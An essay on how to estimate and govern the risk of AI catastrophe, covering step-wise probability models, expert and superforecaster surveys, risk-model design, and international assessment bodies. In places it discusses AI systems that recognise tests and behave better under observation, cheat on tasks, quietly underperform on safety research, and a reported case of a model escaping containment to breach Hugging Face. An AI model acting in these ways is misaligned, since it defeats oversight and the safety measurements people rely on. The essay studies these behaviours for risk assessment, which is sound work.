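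A two-step example shows what happened. If disaster requires two steps, each with a probability of 50 percent, the risk is 25 percent. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, independently of the other, the risk is 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, with equal odds. The median falls to 9 percent, but the mean is still 25 percent. Someone who has to act without knowing which case is real faces a 25 percent chance of disaster. The mean also hardly changed in the interactive model. Bates's result fairly describes how risky most of the possible worlds are, but it is a poor guide to how much precaution is worthwhile.

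The modellers later discussed the model at a workshop, where participants mainly disputed what its steps meant. Several of their scenarios did not fit the fourth step, because an AI system could gain power legally, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure, without first doing $1 trillion of visible damage. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count as damage.

The third step was more difficult to estimate because, even if safe systems are hard to build, careful developers might succeed while reckless ones fail, and the safe systems could then help defend against the dangerous ones. Estimates for the fourth and fifth steps therefore have to average over worlds with and without such safe systems, and over fast and slow progress. Some participants wanted to split the third step into the chance of building a dangerous system and the difficulty of building a safe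 one. They also wanted to replace "advanced capability" with measurable skills, such as hacking or economic manipulation.

Users can also weigh the six steps against broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true. The participants suggested giving the two equal weight. Predictions of doom call for caution partly because people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about. The result depends largely on the comparison group. AI risk looks small if AI is grouped with failed prophecies, but much larger if it is grouped with cases in which a more intelligent species displaced another.

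### Surveys of experts and forecasters

Asking for the overall probability avoids the problems of multiplication, but each respondent may then imagine a different event. For example, in a survey by Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, 272 experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. The risk closest to loss of control was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. The 125 experts who counted this risk among their specialities gave it, on average, about a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 9 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

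These figures are far higher than Carlsmith's and cover a much shorter period, but they use a different definition of catastrophe. The survey counted an event as catastrophic if it caused a loss of at least $100 billion or a severe enough harm to democracy or privacy. Axios opened its July 2026 report on the survey, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", although it gave the broader definition further down. That figure could include estimates from experts who expected an expensive software failure but no deaths.

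The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Treating these risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 percent or more, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and they never asked the experts about the combination. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that having experts rate only their own speciality could raise the estimates further.

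Surveys that compare specialists with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, give some idea of how much estimates depend on who is asked. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The two groups still disagreed about AI after discussing it at length.

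The gap was much wider in a later project whose organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. With only 22 participants, the project can't show how common either view is. The organisers wanted to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds.

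Sceptics may still expect AI to do serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. That was somewhat higher than the experts' median and twice the public's 35 percent. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die, so they disagree with the others partly about how governments behave.

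*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or equally that worried people are more likely to study them. Carlsmith admits a related problem, that most of the friends and colleagues who discussed the argument had chosen to work on it because they were already concerned.

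The wording of a question can also distort an estimate. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23. An estimate of catastrophic risk that depends on the speed of progress needs the probability of rapid progress rather than the expected share of votes for it.

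### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2100. In 2021, skilled forecasters predicted that the best AI model would score 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the organiser's conclusion that machine learning specialists had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters.

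The specialists did better in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
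| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

General pessimism about technology does not explain these errors, because both groups overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

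Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles used in SaferAI's models. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a similar exercise were about right on benchmarks but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Long-range forecasts still go out of date quickly. Soon after the survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* closed, AI reached a coding score that had been forecast for 2030.

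These results concern only the first of Carlsmith's steps, so they do not show that the sceptics are wrong about catastrophe. If a sceptic's estimate of 0.12 percent assumed a 10 percent chance that powerful AI would ever arrive, certainty that it will arrive would raise the estimate to 1.2 percent, still far below 20 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Short-term accuracy is therefore of little help in choosing between 0.12 and 20 percent.

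### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard such estimates. There are two good ways to support a probability. An insurer can count how many similar drivers crashed last year, and an engineer can use tested physics to calculate how likely a bridge is to fail in a storm. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and no tested theory links the behaviour of AI systems to human extinction. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing them as percentages makes them look like measurements.

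The forecasting record supports much of this. If we can't use forecasters' accuracy on checkable questions to decide whom to trust on the risk of catastrophe, there is no way to know whether a forecaster who says 1 percent should have said 0.01 percent. Experience also can't correct the error in time, since a century without a catastrophe would be unsurprising at either probability.

Critics reply that governments cannot avoid such judgements, because a government that does nothing has in effect decided that the risk is too small to justify acting. Carlsmith makes a similar point, and adds that a stated probability is easier to argue with than a phrase like "significant risk". Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that severe restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk, but a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

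They recommend policies that would be helpful across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, but the range can sometimes be enough to decide on costlier policies too. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration should support a precaution that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 percent, but they will disagree about one that is worthwhile only above 5 percent. A government could not find out which side is right by averaging their numbers. The estimates are too unreliable to settle this second kind of decision, but breaking them into steps can still show what evidence would settle it.

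### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's steps as narrower claims that evidence could support or undermine. One of them is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. This claim affects how researchers should read every other measurement. Air contains the same amount of carbon dioxide whether or not a chemist is sampling it, but an AI system that recognises a test might behave better during it. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

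observed rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised).

Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It would misbehave in only 0.5 percent of tests. A system that misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks and recognises no tests would misbehave in 1 percent of tests, so it would look twice as bad as the first system despite being better in real use.

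Even if researchers overcame this problem and measured how often AI systems cheat on their tasks, the rate for one model could still be a poor guide to the rate for its successor, because developers change their training methods between generations.

Such rates could in principle replace part of Carlsmith's fourth step. The calculation would be

serious attempts per year = tasks per year × cheating rate × serious attempts per case of cheating.

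Suppose AI agents perform a billion tasks a year, and one case of cheating in a million is a serious attempt to gain power. A cheating rate of 1 percent would mean 10 such attempts a year, and a rate of 50 percent would mean 500. If only one case of cheating in a billion were such an attempt, both rates would mean fewer than one attempt a year. Nobody has measured this proportion, and it may differ between models. A system that cheats often and clumsily could be less dangerous than one that cheats rarely and hides it.

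Earthquake researchers can partly solve a similar problem by counting small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur, because each step up in magnitude is about ten times rarer than the one before. To do the same for AI, researchers would have to record misbehaviour at many levels of severity, across several generations of models, and find a pattern that holds. They would also need to know how many serious attempts people would catch and reverse.

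An AI system could also raise the risk without seeking power, for instance by doing safety research poorly and not reporting it. Ordinary tests might miss this if the system worked well on everything else.

If AI did half of a developer's safety research and completed 40 percent less of that share than it could have, the developer's total safety research would fall by 20 percent. To estimate the effect on risk, researchers would need to know how common the problem is in real projects, whether people catch the poor work, and how much the missing research would have reduced the danger. A faulty safety test that let a dangerous system pass could matter far more than the lost output.

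Some evidence comes from incidents that affect outsiders. Axios reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform.

Researchers cannot work out how often models break out from a single incident. They would have to count all the runs in which a model could have broken out, including those in which nothing happened. One breach in ten such runs would be alarming, while one in 100,000 would suggest that breaches are rare. Researchers would also need to find out whether the model would have resisted an attempt to stop it, since that separates a loss of control from a reckless intrusion.

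Even a well-measured failure rate would change as people reacted to failures. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to lead to recalls, new laws or bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and one incident in ten becomes a catastrophe. If the yearly risk stays the same, the risk of catastrophe over 20 years is 18 percent. If the first non-catastrophic incident leads to precautions that cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 90 percent, the total falls to about 10 percent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

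Reacting to the measurement can also make it less reliable. A developer that sees a high cheating rate will probably train the next model to cheat less in that kind of test. The model may then be more honest everywhere, or only in situations that resemble the test, and the new score would be the same in both cases.

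## What a credible assessment of AI catastrophe would need

A credible assessment of AI catastrophe would need separate parts that different people could test, dispute and replace. Clouds and radiation are separate parts of the climate calculation, so scientists could argue about clouds for forty years without reopening the question of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared. A survey answer of 1 percent or 20 percent for the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such parts, so if two forecasters disagree only about how well hospitals defend their computers, nobody can tell this from their totals.

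### Shared scenarios and separate modules

One workable design, which draws on several existing proposals, has five modules. The capability module estimates what an AI system can do. The access module covers who can use the system or, if it acts on its own, which computers and accounts it can reach. The third estimates how often people misuse the system or it misbehaves. The defence module estimates how many of those attempts succeed, and the damage module estimates how much harm each success does. This is close to SaferAI's method for cyberattacks, except that access and defence are separate modules, so researchers can vary them.

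The design also suits loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced the panel's findings on how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions there for losing control: an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. These correspond to the modules for misbehaviour, capability and access.

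Every team would run the same scenarios. Each scenario would specify what a developer releases, who gets access, which safeguards apply and what governments require. As in climate modelling, teams could then estimate the consequences of a decision separately from the chance that anyone will make it. The misuse of RCP8.5 suggests that one scenario should carry a clear label as the closest to current practice, because users will otherwise choose their own "business as usual".

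Modellers cannot hold the behaviour of attackers and defenders fixed in the same way, because each side reacts to the other. They could run the modules in three-month steps, so that a wave of attacks in one quarter leads to better defences in the next. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many more uncertain inputs. For a question about the coming year, a simpler model with frequent updates is probably better.

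### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model that can find and exploit software flaws about as well as a skilled professional. The developer could release it to everyone at once, or give hospitals and software companies three months' access first and then admit only customers it has vetted. The question is how much damage ransomware gangs would do to hospitals in the following year under each option. All the numbers are invented.

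| | Without the model | General release | Defenders first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs using the model | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Attempts per gang with the model | – | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per gang without it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate with the model | – | 10% | 6% |
| Success rate without it | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 25 | 70 | 24 |
| Damage at $5 million each | $125 million | $350 million | $120 million |

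The model is equally capable in the last two columns and would get the same benchmark score. The nearly threefold difference in damage comes entirely from access and defence, which a capability test does not measure.

The outputs differ in how much evidence could support them, so they should not all take the same form.

| Module | Output | Form | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success rate against a copy of a hospital network | Distribution | Repeated tests |
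| Access | Number of gangs using the model | Distribution if the developer controls access, band if anyone can download the model | Account records, police reports |
| Misuse | Attempts per gang | Distribution, but a wide one | Past attacks, insurers' records |
| Defence | Share of attempts that succeed | Distribution | Hospital records, trials |
| Damage | Cost of an ordinary attack | Distribution | Past losses |
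| Damage | Cost of an attack on a supplier that hundreds of hospitals share | Order-of-magnitude band | A few comparable cases |
| Damage | Political crisis after such an attack | Narrative | Exercises, history |

A distribution covers only some of the uncertainty. If the model breaks into the copied hospital network in 30 of 100 tests, the usual 95 percent range for its success rate is about 21 to 39 percent. That range accounts for chance variation between tests, but real hospitals may also differ from the copy, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

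The developer could check the estimate that early access would cut the success rate from 5 to 3 percent. If it can admit only half the hospitals at first, it could choose them by lottery and compare their losses with those of the other half.

For the shared supplier, suppose the teams can agree only that the yearly probability of a successful attack is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and that the damage would be between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected annual damage is then between $1 million and $100 million. The low end is negligible, but the high end would add more than a quarter to the damage from a general release. Reporting this range alongside the distribution is more informative than adding a midpoint to the total.

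The political crisis should not be given a probability. For example, the attack might come during an epidemic, ministers might blame a foreign government, and somebody might retaliate. The teams would struggle even to agree on which events count as this outcome, so a figure such as one in a million would only fill a gap in the calculation. Working through the scenario can still be useful, for instance if the teams discover that every hospital in a region depends on the same backup supplier.

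A loss-of-control scenario would have fewer probability distributions. Auditors could list exactly which accounts and networks an AI agent can reach, and testers could measure what it can do. The rate of serious misbehaviour could at best be given as a range, and most of the damage could only be described in words. The UN panel took a similar approach to the Hugging Face breach by separating what happened from what might follow. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

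These different forms partly address the complaint that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are guesses that look like measurements, because they let readers tell the two apart, even though the guesses are no better. More detail would not necessarily help, since the results of very detailed models can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that current data justify such models.

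### Attack chains and networks of causes

A September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues compares two ways of building such models. SaferAI's method traces particular attacks step by step. The other, which several of the same researchers had proposed, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that damage will exceed an agreed limit.

Each node in the network is a variable, such as whether a model can write hostile software, and arrows lead to it from its causes. Defences are nodes too. Suppose the network gives a 10 percent chance that a new model will push damage over the limit. A trial then finds that beginners can carry out an attack with the model's help. If this result is four times as likely when a model is that dangerous as when it is not, the odds change from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability rises to 31 percent.

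The method can require many probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities, so one with ten causes needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so the basic version cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need both kinds of model, since the two are used to answer different questions. A hospital regulator choosing between better backups and faster repairs needs to know where attacks fail, which the step-by-step model shows. An authority deciding whether a developer may release a model cares more about the limit.

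A risk model can include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of today's risk models give something like a lower bound on the total risk. If the individual estimates are sound, a total above the acceptable limit is a good reason to withhold an AI system, but a total below it does not show that the system is safe.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

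Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call dark speculation to reduce the number of disasters nobody has thought of. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and then writes another story.

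The mathematics comes from insurance. If N catastrophes happen in a given period and the first costs Z₁, the second Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

J = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

Suppose catastrophes of one kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year and an average cost of ξ. The expected annual loss is then λ × ξ. A catastrophe that happens once in 50 years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. The variance is

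λ × (σ² + ξ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost. If the cost is always exactly $50 billion, σ is zero and the annual loss has a standard deviation of about $7 billion, seven times its average. An insurer that set aside only the average would be bankrupt after one bad year.

An analyst who relies only on history would estimate λ as the number of past events divided by the number of years. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the answer is zero. Carpenter and colleagues therefore compare their method with an analyst who does no organised speculation but still notices a given imaginable risk with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate falls short by

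(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for each risk. With π at 0.3, the shortfall in the example is $700 million a year. If the analyst gradually becomes more alert, π rises, so organised speculation helps most at the start. Carpenter and colleagues recommend continuing as long as the next story is worth more than it costs to write and price, counting both the better estimate and any ideas for prevention.

The formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate instead of the true risk, so it can give a large shortfall even when the casual analyst is nearly right. Suppose the true expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the underwriters put it at $3 billion. The casual analyst's estimate is 0.3 × $3 billion, or $900 million, which is close to the true figure, yet the formula gives a shortfall of $2.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues' main result also assumes that errors in the imagined losses average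 out to zero, and nobody can check this for disasters that have never happened.

They guard against exaggeration by keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, so that a sceptical underwriter can assign a very low frequency to a terrifying story. This safeguard is sensible, and most AI scenarios lack it. But underwriters learned their trade from fires, storms and thefts, so their scepticism could also be wrong.

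The stories are also too specific to price one by one. A car bomb on one street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters would need to price a class of similar attacks. The classes must not overlap, or the agency will count the same danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that disasters arrive independently, though they acknowledge that one attack may encourage others and that a power failure may disrupt the banks. Such links would leave the expected total unchanged if each rate is right, but would make very bad years more likely.

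The stories may be more useful than the prices. Carpenter and colleagues want each one to include a decision that could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A developer that monitors requests could alert the authorities long before the attack. But publishing the story is risky, because attackers can read it too, and a misaligned AI system might learn which kinds of misbehaviour people are watching for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the speculation private.

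### AI 2027 and government exercises

Carpenter and colleagues list *AI 2027* among earlier attempts to foresee an AI catastrophe through scenarios, and consider such work underdeveloped. *AI 2027* is still unusually easy to check for a story, because it gives dates and quantities, which its writers later graded. It is best treated as a narrative scenario. The AI Futures Project's models let others change the assumptions about technical progress, but no comparable model covers what governments and rival companies do in the story. A reader who finds one event implausible therefore can't work out how much less likely the ending becomes. The main writers of *AI 2027* are also its main forecasters, so it has no equivalent of the sceptical underwriter.

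The US government's terrorism insurance exercise has different gaps. Insurers report what they would lose in an attack, but not how likely it is. The exercise also covers one local event and assumes that the attack succeeds, much as the National Academies' war scenarios take the number of warheads as given. An AI version would need to add the steps before the attack, when developers and regulators could intervene.

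Both could provide inputs to the modules. A team could use the first few months of *AI 2027* as a shared scenario, replace the fixed story with ranges for what AI systems can do and who can use them, and ask insurers to estimate the losses. The later parts, in which AI far exceeds human ability, would remain a narrative.

### Testing the models and keeping them current

Running several models on the same scenarios would show which conclusions depend on a particular team's assumptions. Suppose three teams estimate the hospital damage from a general release at $90 million, $350 million and $2 billion, and the damage if defenders get access first at $35 million, $120 million and $800 million. Their totals differ widely, but all three find that early access for defenders cuts the damage by at least 60 percent. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions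 than an accurate total. It would not help a regulator with a damage limit of $500 million, who would have to decide which team to believe because only the third team's estimates exceed the limit.

Weather forecasters can combine models by giving more weight to those with a better track record. AI risk models have no track record for catastrophes, so for now any weights would be guesses.

The best available test is to make dated predictions of the intermediate quantities. Before the release, each team would predict how many gangs will have used the model by June, how many days hospitals will take to install repairs, and what share of attacks will succeed. If a team gives 90 percent ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the true values should fall inside them. If only ten do, the ranges are too narrow, and the team's ranges for rarer events are probably too narrow as well. Passing this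 test would support the modules for access, misuse and defence, but would not validate the estimate for the shared supplier.

Each team should submit its first estimates before seeing anyone else's, because an early number can anchor later ones. Critics said this happened with the range for climate sensitivity.

Controlled trials can check other parts of a model. If a model predicts, for example, that beginners succeed twice as often with AI, a trial with volunteers could test this before anyone adds the result to the model. Such trials will become more important as criminals adopt AI. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become hard to observe, so future ransomware records may provide no baseline for measuring uplift.

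When there is no outcome to test a model against, modellers can at least vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, but one that fails them is too fragile to support a decision.

Developers may learn to do well on whatever indicators regulators use. The workshop participants worried about this, about unreported results, and about AI systems that recognise tests. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Secret tests built for a particular scenario would be harder to train for than a public benchmark, and evaluators could change them between releases. A developer whose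 models look harmless in tests but keep appearing in incident reports would also deserve closer examination. Using language models as substitute experts adds a related problem, because a system similar to the one being assessed would help estimate its danger.

The models would also go out of date quickly. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold over a six-year assessment cycle like the IPCC's.

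Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a register of assumptions, with the evidence for each, and updating the model when an assumption fails. They would also update it after the arrival of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. The workshop participants disagreed on how often to update the model, and feared that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up. Dividing the model into separate modules would make updates easier. If hospitals started installing repairs twice as fast, one team could revise the defence module in a week, and the others could rerun their models without rebuilding them.

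### The bodies that exist

| | Task | Latest output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science on advanced AI for governments | Second edition, February 2026 | Existing research |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year | Preliminary report, July 2026, and a brief on the Hugging Face breach, September 2026 | Existing research |
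| EU Code of Practice | Commit companies to modelling the risks of their own AI systems | Separate assessments by each company | The company's own data |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 220 pages and 1,451 references. The series began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and makes no policy recommendations. Its writers must acknowledge where and why experts disagree, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The series also includes short updates between editions, such as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management. These updates make it the quickest of the international assessments so far, but other people would have to build the models for it to summarise.

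The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* explains that they serve for three years, independently of governments and companies. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

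The panel can also publish briefs on urgent subjects, and it published the first within months of the Hugging Face breach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. It also questions the panel's independence because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. The article notes that governments founded the panel without agreeing on how it would make its rules.

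Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. The omission affects modelling as well as blame, because modellers who treat AI as something that simply happens are unlikely to include the developer's release decision as an input. In one passage, the panel's preliminary report does attribute harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, which Salvaggio considers sensible but inconsistent with the definition.

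A mandate to summarise existing research gives neither body a right to see companies' internal data. Even METR, which worked inside Anthropic, could publish its evidence only with heavy redactions. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the companies do the modelling themselves, so they have the data but also an interest in the result. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these and that experts do not agree on what they are. A company could therefore choose a lenient method and defend it as current practice.

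Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which regulators require developers to model specified scenarios, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Participants in the 2026 workshop added that an auditor should not also sell services to the developer. Jackson and colleagues propose research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a friendly one.

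Touzet and colleagues also found that industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine probability estimates with firm requirements that apply no matter how small the estimated risk is. The UN panel's first lesson from the Hugging Face breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Developers can justify cutting off a dangerous test from the internet without estimating a distribution of damages. Firm guarantees about the AI system itself are much harder to give, because developers do not understand its internal workings well enough.

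Secrecy limits all of this. Jackson and colleagues recommend sharing a model's main findings widely, but giving detailed scenarios, input values and parts of the model's structure only to trusted technical bodies. They also want legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have fixed it, and a neutral organisation to collect such reports, as NASA does for aviation safety. Restricting access in this way is probably the best compromise available, but it gives up some of the openness that made climate science reliable. Outsiders found the faulty Uzbek data because anyone could examine it. At least two rival teams should therefore have access to the confidential parts and be free to publish that they disagree, even when they cannot publish their reasons.

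### Copying the IPCC

The IPCC is the obvious template for an international assessment of AI risk. Its reports draw on models that independent groups built and compared. Governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, so they cannot easily disown the findings. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, credit the panel with putting climate change firmly on the international agenda, but warn against assuming that its approach transfers easily.

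They are concerned that the IPCC's emphasis on global averages drew attention away from local conditions. An AI assessment could make the same mistake if it reported worldwide losses from cyberattacks but overlooked a country with few security staff that lost its only hospital network. They also describe a trade-off between scientific detachment and usefulness. The IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technology that barely existed. The scientists largely avoided the political question of whether people would accept giving up so much land for it. Scenarios in which AI companies agree to slow down would raise similar political questions.

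Their third concern, the pursuit of consensus, is the most serious for catastrophes. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, new results suggested that the sea might rise much faster than earlier assessments had found. The method was new and the scientists could not agree on it, so the IPCC left the results out of its headline estimates. Officials planning a coastal city might have wanted to know about a small chance of a very large rise. An assessment of AI catastrophe consists largely of such possibilities, so requiring every author to agree would remove much of what governments need to know.

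Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that political pressure can make consensus reports too cautious, and that AI developers would add commercial pressure. They also suggest that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change. The sea-level case fits this, but some of the early temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were too high and others too low.

Published dissent would be a better safeguard than a different average. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the IPCC's rules already allow minority reports on its summaries, but that scientists rarely use them. Hulme sets out the case for helping dissenters to write them, which would show that the assessment had treated their views fairly. The drawback is that lobbyists can cite any disagreement as proof that nobody knows anything. A modular assessment could reasonably require dissenters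 to name the module they dispute, give their own number and state which dated prediction they expect to come out differently. Dissent in this form would be much harder to exploit, and the predictions might show within a year or two who was right.

When the IPCC began in 1988, research groups had been building and comparing climate models for years. An AI panel that copied its procedures today would have very few models of AI catastrophe to assess. The first task is therefore to pay several teams to build them, which needs neither a treaty nor the approval of every government.

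The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed that a UN process involving governments produce broad reports over several years, while independent scientists outside the UN assess the risks of advanced AI every year. It warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might water down the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from including governments. The UN then created a panel of independent scientists that reports annually on a very broad subject, which is close to the arrangement Carnegie had advised against. The panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face breach suggests that the warning was at least partly too pessimistic. Still, the International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject and a longer record of regular updates, so it is the more natural place to compare the models once several teams have built them.
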